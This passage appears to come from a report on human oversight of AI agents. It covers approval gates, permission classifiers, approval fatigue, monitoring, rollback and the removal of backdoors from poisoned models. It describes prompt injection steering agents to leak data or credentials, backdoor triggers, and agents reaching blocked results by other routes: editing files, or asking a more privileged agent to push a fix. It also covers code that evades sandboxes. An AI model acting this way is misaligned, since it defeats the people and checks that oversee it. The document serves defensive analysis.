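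The reference also has to be easy to use. In Li and colleagues' experiment, interrupting people helped most where checking was simple. The share who noticed something rose from 9.8 per cent with the notice to 50 per cent with alerts in the web-search task, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in the travel-booking task, which required a detailed comparison. The haulage company could show the order next to the invoice, so that the clerk doesn't have to open another program to find it.

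An organisation can measure d by seeding, which means mixing known errors into the outputs that people review. Airport X-ray machines have long done this by occasionally adding an image of a fake weapon to the scan of a real bag. If the haulage company seeded 50 false invoices over several months and the clerk caught 15, the estimate of d would be 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 18 to 45 per cent. The company would need a reliable way to remove the seeded invoices before it paid them.

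Seeding may also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is thin. In Li and colleagues' study, more than 90 per cent of the people who noticed an attack after reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers therefore recommend practice on simulated attacks, but they did not test whether people caught more attacks afterwards. The doctors were still susceptible after 20 hours of AI training. Frequent seeding can also give misleading results, because reviewers who expect an error every day may look harder than those who expect one every year.

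The evidence that specialists make better reviewers is mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports an experiment in which radiologists read brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3 per cent with it, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, and the errors were false alarms, whereas the poisoned triage model misses real danger. Still, experience seems to help when reviewers have it in the exact judgement they are checking. Developers who worked in security did not have the same protection when the flaw was in cryptography they rarely used. For the triage model, an emergency nurse is therefore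 likely to be a better reviewer than an AI engineer.

There is less direct evidence for limiting workload, but developers repeatedly mentioned time pressure in the interviews. One security specialist said he was too rushed to make his code secure. Another developer tried to generate a random encryption key, ran short of time, and accepted the poisoned tool's fixed key. Approving one request after another also causes fatigue, which matters most when a system can't act without permission.

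Slower review can catch more because the formula depends on n multiplied by d. Suppose the haulage company's clerk recognises one false invoice in ten when spending 48 seconds on each, and nine in ten when taking three minutes to compare the invoice with the order. On a day when one of the 600 invoices is false, the clerk has a 10 per cent chance of catching it by checking them all quickly. At the slower pace, the clerk can check only 160 invoices, chosen at random, but has a 24 per cent chance of catching the false one. The company must then either hold the other 440 invoices or pay them unchecked. Checking all 600 with the same care would take 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four full-time clerks.

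## People approving actions

If the haulage company lets its model pay invoices as well as label them, the model becomes an agent, and a wrong label can send money out of the company's account. A reviewer who finds the error the next morning is too late to stop the payment. An approval gate makes the agent wait for permission before it acts.

### How a gate works

The agent proposes an action, such as paying a supplier £4,200. The surrounding software uses a rule to determine whether the action needs permission. If it does, a person sees a description of the action and approves or refuses it, and the software then carries it out or drops it.

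Like the triage nurse, the person only has to know that the company doesn't owe the £4,200, not that the model is compromised. A refusal stops the payment whatever caused the error. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the gate in Anthropic's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: too much initiative, an honest mistake, malicious instructions in something it read, or a goal of its own. In each case, the defence is to block the action. A command from a backdoored agent, like those in Hu and colleagues' experiments, would have to pass the same gate.

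The gate fails if the description hides what the action will do, or if the rule lets the action through without asking anyone.

### Descriptions that hide the effect

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the haulage company's business. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

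The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers act as approvers, with 20 using each of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer decided whether to approve six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved (per cent) | Harmless requests approved (per cent) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
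| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the combined effect may also have helped, but the adjusted difference from the log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval that included no effect. It didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either prompt. As in the trials with doctors, bad cases were much more common than in real use, so real approval rates for harmful requests could well be higher. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals with the fuller prompt take 55 minutes.

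Even a person who sees the exact command may not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out a software project's temporary files. A file inside the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove some temporary files in one project and all the source code in another.

The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and records what changes. A separate model reads a short report of the effects, and the system then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, Caper blocked the harmful command 84.3 per cent of the time. It blocked 1.0 per cent of the harmless versions, compared with 61.8 per cent when the same approving model did not have the report.

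A person could read such a report too, although Wu and colleagues did not test that. The method works only for effects that the system can undo, so it would suit a change to the haulage company's ledger but not a bank transfer. Code could also get past the method by detecting the sandbox or waiting before doing harm.

### Actions the rule leaves out

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. In auto mode, a classifier (here, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action) does most of the approving. Actions that only read files go ahead without a check. So do edits to files within the project, because developers can normally review and reverse them. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision.

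Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks that left the scope of the user's permission unclear. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8 per cent were edits within the project, which never reached the classifier. Overall, auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Of the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

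Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so these figures don't estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But a human approver would miss the same actions, because they can't refuse a request they never receive. If the haulage company's rule covered payments but not changes to suppliers' bank details, a compromised agent could change the details, and a clerk could then approve a genuine payment to the wrong account.

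### Approval fatigue

People who answer one permission prompt after another tend to stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 per cent of prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97 per cent.

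A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic contrasts the 3 per cent of permission requests that users reject with the 39 per cent of plans they reject, but this is weak evidence about attention because people also reject plans when they would prefer a different approach. Users' settings are better evidence. About 62 per cent of users had either turned off all permission prompts at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt turned off.

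Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

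The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The test has weaknesses, but they cannot easily explain a gap as large as that between 13.6 and 89 per cent. Anthropic was testing its own product, in a post that announced the product as the new default. The commands came from the researchers, who inserted them into the prompts, and not from a poisoned model. A backdoored agent might propose something far less obvious, such as paying a plausible invoice, and the classifier's 89 per cent may not hold for such actions. Developers at work might also read more carefully than the testers, who had no projects of their own at risk.

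### Combining a person with a classifier

A company could require both the classifier and a person to approve an action. The classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and people missed 86.4 per cent. If their misses were independent, about 9.5 per cent of the dangerous commands (0.11 × 0.864) would pass both checks. If people missed everything the classifier missed, 11 per cent would pass.

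In the experiment described in Anthropic's post, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

110 commands, or 10.4 per cent, would have passed both the classifier and the testers. Testers stopped about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to spot. Adding a person who approved commands as these testers did would have cut the share getting through by only about half a percentage point. A more careful person who stopped 60 per cent of the commands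 the classifier allowed would have cut it to 4.4 per cent.

The result is very different if the classifier only flags actions and a person makes the final decision. If people treated flagged commands as the testers treated ordinary prompts, they would approve 800 of the 937, and only 137 dangerous commands would stay blocked. People would surely look harder at a few flagged requests than at hundreds of routine ones. But letting them overrule the classifier can't stop more dangerous actions. It helps by letting them release harmless actions the classifier blocked by mistake.

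Such mistakes seem rare in ordinary use. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions must switch modes or run the command personally.

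### What each does better

The main argument for automation is that fatigue doesn't affect a classifier. Developers can also improve it after testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to mislead Claude agents with malicious instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because the success rate was only 0.09 per cent with all permission checks off, so there was almost nothing for it to stop.

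In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. Willison also points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

People have an advantage over the classifier when approving actions because they know what they meant. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user would know they hadn't given. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful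 human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A person can also be accountable for a decision. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of Anthropic customer stories, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every step himself when he works on live systems, because he remains responsible for what happens. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts are promotional, but they show where some heavy users still want to decide for themselves.

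They also suggest a problem with Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. If users save manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain serious harm more often even if people and the classifier were equally good at stopping it.

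### Choosing what needs approval

Approving a plan takes one decision, and people seem willing to reject plans. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the plan before important work begins, and asking again when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Approving only the plan is weak protection against a backdoor, because the agent may propose a sensible plan and later open a file that contains the trigger. Approving every step would give the user a chance to catch the change in the agent's behavior, but it produces many prompts, and a user who judges each step separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps.

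Many systems therefore ask people to approve only the most important actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

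Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) summarises official guidance from May 2026, which similarly recommends mandatory human approval for high-risk actions by AI agents. TechInformed reports that the agencies' examples include resetting a system and deleting critical records. According to CyberScoop, the guidance leaves it to the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. This is essential if the agent may be compromised, because it could otherwise classify a harmful action as routine.

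At the haulage company, an agent that takes five actions on each of 600 invoices a day would generate 3,000 approval requests if every action needed approval. Requiring approval only for payments would cut that to 600. The company could also have ordinary software compare each invoice with its order and send only the mismatches to a clerk. With 30 mismatches a day, the clerk could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour and a half. The contractor's marked invoices would be among the mismatches if they had no matching order.

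### A second approver

Under two-person approval, an action goes ahead only if two people separately agree. If each stopped 70 per cent of dangerous actions and their misses were independent, together they would stop 91 per cent. Two people as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop only about 25 per cent. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because both may read the same misleading description, or each may assume the other has checked the action. The method makes more sense for a few important actions than for routine prompts. Unlike a single approver, it also protects against one dishonest employee.

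Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after an outage in December 2025 disrupted a service that tracks customers' cloud spending. The company denied that its coding agent, Kiro, was to blame. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The effect of the new rule is unknown, and The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer.

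### Leaving less to approve

Narrow permissions reduce the number of decisions people have to make. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that let it write only within its workspace and denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. The haulage company could limit its agent to paying suppliers already on a list, up to a daily total. A clerk would then approve only additions to the list and payments above the limit.

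These limits also work when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing an instruction to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. The instruction came from the user, so a check against the user's wishes could not find anything unusual. Blocking the outside address, or keeping the passwords out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the theft. Willison also prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

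An agent's permissions can still be wider than they look. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an agent at Anthropic that could investigate faults and post messages but couldn't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. The haulage company would likewise need to check which other agents its invoice agent can contact and what those agents are allowed to do.

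## Monitoring, shutdown and rollback

Some faults are visible only across many outputs, so a clerk who approves payments one at a time can't see them. In the hospital with the poisoned triage model, each nurse corrects one or two scores a week and suspects nothing. A weekly table of scores by injury and medicine would show 14 patients with head injuries who take blood thinners, all with a score of 4. The table would come too late for those patients, but it would let somebody stop the model sooner.

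### Signals that a model has changed

The simplest signal is a shift in output statistics. Suppose the haulage company's model normally marks 70 per cent of its 600 daily invoices "pay". That is 420 on average, with a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 11. An alarm set at three standard deviations from the average would go off above 454 or below 386. It would catch a fault that made the model approve every invoice, but not the contractor's backdoor, which affects one invoice every 20 working days.

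Breaking the totals down by group makes small faults easier to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later grouped the mentions by the personality users had chosen for the chatbot. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This comparison led staff to a training reward that favoured such words. However, they first counted the word only because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses and asked for it to be included in a check.

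Operators can also ask the running model the same test questions every hour and compare its answers with those recorded at release. A changed answer may indicate altered weights, a new template or a fault in the serving software. This test would miss a backdoor that was already in the model at release, because the recorded answers came from the backdoored model.

A file-integrity alarm similarly recomputes the hashes of the weights, template and system prompt, and warns staff if any differs from the release record. It too misses anything that went wrong before release.

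Complaints from users can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are slow and hard to interpret. They also depend on the affected person noticing the error and objecting to it, and a supplier who gets paid for a false invoice has no reason to object.

### Estimating the exposure

A rough estimate of how many outputs a fault has affected is

requests per hour × share affected × hours until stopped

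The haulage company handles 75 invoices an hour, and one in 12,000 has the contractor's mark. If nobody notices the fault for a working year of 1,920 hours, the company will make an estimated 12 false payments (75 × 1/12,000 × 1,920). At £4,200 each, they cost £50,400. Once staff know about the fault, each extra hour's delay in stopping the system adds less than a hundredth of a payment, so noticing the fault sooner would save the company far more than stopping the system faster.

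The balance is different for a hypothetical chat service with 100,000 requests an hour. A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of them for 24 days reaches about 460,000 requests. If the share then rises to 16 per cent, each further hour adds 16,000, as many as 20 hours at the earlier rate. Both percentages come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

### Three incidents in 2025

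Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published accounts of faults that reached their users. Anthropic's is the postmortem, OpenAI's is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and xAI's is a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. None of the three incidents was data poisoning by an outsider. The table also includes the time it took to stop Grok's replies, which comes from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

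| | OpenAI's GPT-4o, April | xAI's Grok, May | Anthropic's Claude, August and September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A training update that made the model too eager to please | An unauthorised edit to the system prompt | Three faults in the systems that run the model |
| First signal | An impression, before launch, that the behaviour was slightly off | Replies about South African politics to unrelated questions | Complaints about worse answers |
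| Who noticed | Expert testers, then users and staff | Users and journalists | Users |
| Time to act | About three days to a first patch, five to a full rollback | A few hours | 8 to 30 days, depending on the fault |
| Remedy | New prompt instructions, then the previous version | Public prompts, stricter review, a round-the-clock monitoring team | Corrected routing, reversal of two changes, better tests |

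OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also what an attacker would use for rating poisoning. In this case the problem came from ordinary feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

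Some expert testers felt that something was wrong with the update, but it did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check for this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to please people would score well on them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when such measures look good.

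OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on a Thursday. Staff monitored early usage over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and started a rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them had received seriously bad advice, 50,000 people would have been affected.

Anthropic's longest-running fault began on 5 August, when 0.8 per cent of requests to its Sonnet 4 model started going to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, a change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change because it seemed routine.

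Test questions could easily have missed the fault at its original level. A tester would have needed about 375 independent questions to have a 95 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Even then the answer might have been acceptable, because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each question would also have needed its own conversation, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. For the same reason, the fault affected some users much more than others. About 30 per cent of active Claude Code users had at least one message go to a wrong server.

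Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. Output statistics can catch that kind of error, and Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. Its privacy rules had slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, but that delay does not justify letting engineers read every conversation.

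In the Grok incident, somebody got around xAI's review process at about 3:15 a.m. and changed the chatbot's prompt to tell it how to answer on a political topic. An alarm that compared the live prompt with the last reviewed version could have alerted staff within minutes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts that xAI had already blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change for a controversy in February, so the company had reason to want such an alarm.

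Publishing the prompts was a sensible remedy, but it depended on xAI keeping the public copy up to date. When Grok produced antisemitic replies in July, xAI blamed a prompt that included wording missing from the published history. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

### Closer matches from 2026

The known cases from 2026 only partly resemble poisoning. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in its coding agent. A lower default for how long the model reasons lasted 34 days, a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning lasted 15, and an instruction to write briefly lasted four. Nobody attacked the system, and the underlying model was unaffected.

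The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several types of test, and finding its cause took over a week. Users again noticed the problem before Anthropic's evaluations detected it, seven months after the company had promised more sensitive ones. This suggests that user complaints remain a necessary signal, though it doesn't prove that the new evaluations failed, because the faults were different in kind from the earlier ones.

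The July intrusion at Hugging Face started with a malicious dataset. It attacked the machines that processed it and was not meant to influence what a model learned. The first signal was automatic. A language model sorted through security records, and a combination of warnings revealed the intruder, which had spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

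Some activists also want to poison AI models by publishing false or corrupted material. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says large commercial models are difficult targets because developers filter their data. It says systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are at greater risk because they often have narrower datasets and fewer checks.

### What to do after an alarm

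Staff usually have to act before they know the cause, and they can limit the model in several ways.

- **Restrict it.** The haulage company could let the model continue with small payments to established suppliers and hold everything else. This helps only if staff can tell which outputs are at risk.
- **Switch to a manual process.** Nurses can go back to scoring patients themselves.
- **Stop it.** Holding supplier payments for a day is usually harmless. A hospital can't hold patients, so it needs the manual process ready before it stops the model.
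- **Roll it back.** An earlier version restores the service, but it may contain the same fault.

OpenAI combined two of these when it changed the system prompt on Sunday night and rolled back the model on Monday. The prompt change was quick and reduced much of the harm while the slower rollback was under way.

An alarm may be false, so the decision to stop a model depends on what each mistake would cost. Stopping is worthwhile when qH is greater than C, where q is the probability that the alarm is real, H is the hourly harm from a real fault, and C is the hourly cost of stopping. Suppose manual work costs the haulage company an extra £50 an hour, while a faulty model could lose it £2,000 an hour. The company should stop the model if the chance of a real fault is above 2.5 per cent. Nobody will know q precisely during an incident, but staff should be free to stop a model on weak evidence when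 stopping costs much less than a fault would. They should agree on the threshold, and on who can act on it, before an alarm occurs.

To stop an agent, staff have to close the program, cancel any queued payments, and revoke any passwords or keys the agent could use. An intruder who caused the fault may have the same keys. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

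### Which version to go back to

Suppose the alarm comes in October, while version 3 is running, and the haulage company's models have this history:

```
Base model (another firm)
├── Pilot, January: invoices with labels from staff only
├── Version 1, March: 40,000 invoices, 200 of them false
│   └── Version 2, June: version 1 plus newer invoices
│       └── Version 3, September: version 2 plus newer invoices
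└── Another company's contract checker
```

Rolling back to version 2 or version 1 would not remove the backdoor, because it entered with the March data. The clean training in June and September may have weakened it, but the company can't measure that without knowing the trigger. Only the pilot is older than the false invoices, and it is probably less accurate, so the company might use it with more manual checks.

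The fix would be much easier if an intruder had changed version 3's file after release, because the company could reload the signed original.

If the base model's pretraining data was poisoned, every model built on it is suspect, including the pilot and the other company's contract checker. Fine-tuning may have weakened the behaviour in some of them, but none dates from before the corruption, so the company would need a different base model. The NSA guidance warns that models can inherit corruption in this way and advises organisations to track which training data went into each line of models.

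The date of the first bad output is only the latest date on which the fault could have entered. A backdoor may have been in the model for months before anyone used the trigger, so that date alone isn't enough to decide how far to roll back.

Faults can also pass from one model to another through data. OpenAI's developers reused model outputs as training examples, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. A version tree that records only where the weights came from could miss faults passed on through data.

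OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data for later models. For GPT-5.5 in its coding agent, Codex, it added an instruction to suppress the habit of mentioning goblins, and it published a command for users who want to remove that instruction. Because the instruction hides the behaviour without changing the weights, it is adequate for this habit but would be a poor remedy for a backdoor.

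A rollback can also bring back old faults in the surrounding software. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the model's most likely next token. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug. A safe rollback therefore restores weights, prompt, template and serving software that have already run together.

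### Repairing the model

The most dependable repair is to remove the poisoned data and retrain from a clean starting point. This might take hours for the invoice model, but for a large pretrained model it would mean repeating the most expensive stage of development.

Somebody first has to find the data, which the haulage company could do with its signed ledger. Without such a record, developers can estimate how much each training example contributed to a bad output. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses these estimates, called influence functions, to look for the examples responsible and then remove their effect.

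Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if unidentified poison stays in the data, because the poison plants the trigger again. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that if the company found 150 of the 200 false invoices, the remaining 50 might still be enough for a working backdoor.

The NSA guidance suggests adding clean data during training to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, since extra clean data made little difference to their attacks. More usefully, the guidance also recommends that developers verify the signed training database at the start of each run, and abort the run and audit the database if the check fails.

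Unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested this on image classifiers, with the poisoned examples already identified, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled examples to forget, but not with 5,000.

Researchers have tried to remove backdoors with unknown triggers by removing a known backdoor, in the hope that the others will disappear with it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with about 1 to 8 billion weights. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time by placing the trigger in ordinary text that continued normally. A removal run used about 200 such texts among some 20,000.

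In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that forced capital or lower-case letters. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived almost intact when the researchers removed others. Training on the same amount of text without triggers removed none of the backdoors.

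Bouger and colleagues explain this by how similar the removals are inside the model. Let dᵢ(ℓ) be the average change that removal i makes to the activations of component ℓ when the model reads a given trigger. The distance between removals i and j is then

Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|, summed over all components ℓ

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when this distance was small. But a defender can't calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, so the measure is more useful for explaining the results than for predicting whether a repair has worked. The triggers were also all strings of three rare words, and an attacker could choose something quite different.

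*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports better results from planting a harmless backdoor first and then unlearning it, an approach similar to Kim and Lee's. Across 115 experiments, the planting step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and unlearning removed almost all of the rest. When a model contained several backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others, so about 13 per cent survived. If three unknown backdoors each independently had a 13 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be about 35 per cent.

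*BackFlush* (2026) also adds and then removes extra backdoor data, and reports that this eliminates existing backdoors. One version of the method kept the model useful, while another made it noticeably worse.

There is less evidence on whether the behaviour returns later. Bouger and colleagues measured success at the end of a short removal run, not after months of updates. Some backdoors outlast safety training, and other planted behaviours appear only when a user fine-tunes the model. An attacker may also target the repair. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attack that poisons some of the examples a model is meant to forget. The model can then seem repaired until a trigger brings the old behaviour back. The haulage company should therefore include the marked invoices it knows about in the tests it runs after every later round of training.

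### Logs, reports and rehearsals

Staff need logs to find out which outputs a fault affected and which version produced them. For each invoice, the haulage company could record the time, the full text that reached the model, the output, the hashes of the weights and prompt, and the clerk's decision. A separate record of every change to the system would help staff trace complaints to their causes, which Anthropic struggled to do in August 2025.

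Large logs are useful only if someone can analyse them quickly. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

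An incident report should at least give the cause, the first sign of the problem, the times, the number of affected outputs and the remedy. Anthropic's 2025 account gives enough dates and percentages for outsiders to judge how long each fault lasted. xAI gave the time of the edit but, as VentureBeat noted, did not say who made it or how it got past the approval process.

Staff also need to rehearse the manual fallback. One clerk at the haulage company can carefully check only 160 of a day's 600 invoices, so a five-day stoppage would leave a backlog of 2,200. The company could run one day each quarter without the model and time the work. On the same day, staff could load an earlier version of the model on a spare server and check that the person with authority to stop the model can be reached and still has the right password.

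## When the overseer or the evidence is compromised

To stop the haulage company's model, an overseer needs a working password, a screen that shows what the model is doing, and records to check its activity against. An attacker can target any of these instead of the model, since the overseer's data and software are as open to tampering as anyone else's. The attacker can also deceive, threaten or bribe the overseer.

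### Oversight as a target

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyses human oversight as if it were software, looking for its weak points. Most of the team work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and two members helped Sterz and colleagues define the four conditions for effective oversight. The team attacked no real system and did not estimate how likely or damaging each threat is.

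The analysis began with a data-flow diagram, which shows who sends what to whom. Users send inputs to the AI system and get outputs back. The system sends data about its operation to the overseers, who can send back corrections or a shutdown command. The overseers pass this data to their own software to help interpret it. They also report to management, which gives them instructions, and receive guidelines from an outside advisory board. Users can send reports directly to the overseers.

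A trust boundary lies wherever information passes between parties with different rights. Ditz and colleagues identified five: between users and the AI system, users and overseers, the AI system and overseers, overseers and management, and overseers and the board. They did not include one between overseers and their software, which seems a weakness, because most overseers, like the triage nurse, see the AI system only through that software. Anyone who controls the software can therefore control what those overseers know about the system.

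The paper uses STRIDE, a 1999 checklist named after the initials of its six threat categories, to find threats. The paper's example is an eye clinic where an AI system suggests diagnoses from retinal scans.

- **Spoofing** means using someone else's identity. A doctor might give the password for remote access to a person posing as the clinic's IT support.
- **Tampering** means altering data or a system. It includes poisoned training data, and also a patient's doctored contact lens that makes the model misread the scan.
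- **Repudiation**, as the paper uses the term, means carrying out forbidden operations that nobody can trace. A bribed overseer might change a record and then edit the log.
- **Information disclosure** means reading data without permission. A visitor left alone in a consulting room might copy patients' files.
- **Denial of service** means making a system unavailable. Ransomware could disable the clinic's network while the scanner, which also works offline, keeps examining patients without proper oversight.
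- **Elevation of privilege** means gaining extra rights. An attacker who controls the scanner might exploit a flaw in the clinic's shared storage to read files that the scanner has no right to open.

The categories overlap. For example, the paper lists a malicious USB device under repudiation but describes its use as tampering. The overlap matters little in a checklist, which is meant to prompt questions. The table matches the threats and countermeasures to the four conditions.

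| Condition | How an attacker could undermine it | Main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the situation | Poison the model, or disable the overseers' software | Records of components and training data; simulated attacks; network monitoring |
| Power to intervene | Cut the overseers' connection, or gain rights that override theirs | Traffic limits; intrusion detection; simulated attacks |
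| Self-control | Threaten an overseer, or act under a stolen identity | Training; encryption; a secure way to report threats |
| Fitting intentions | Bribe an overseer | Anti-bribery training; disclosure of conflicts of interest |

These are standard security measures. Ditz and colleagues call them a minimum and say their effectiveness for oversight still needs testing. Most protect accounts, machines and connections, so they would not help an overseer who receives a false document through a secure connection.

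### Changing an answer without changing the model

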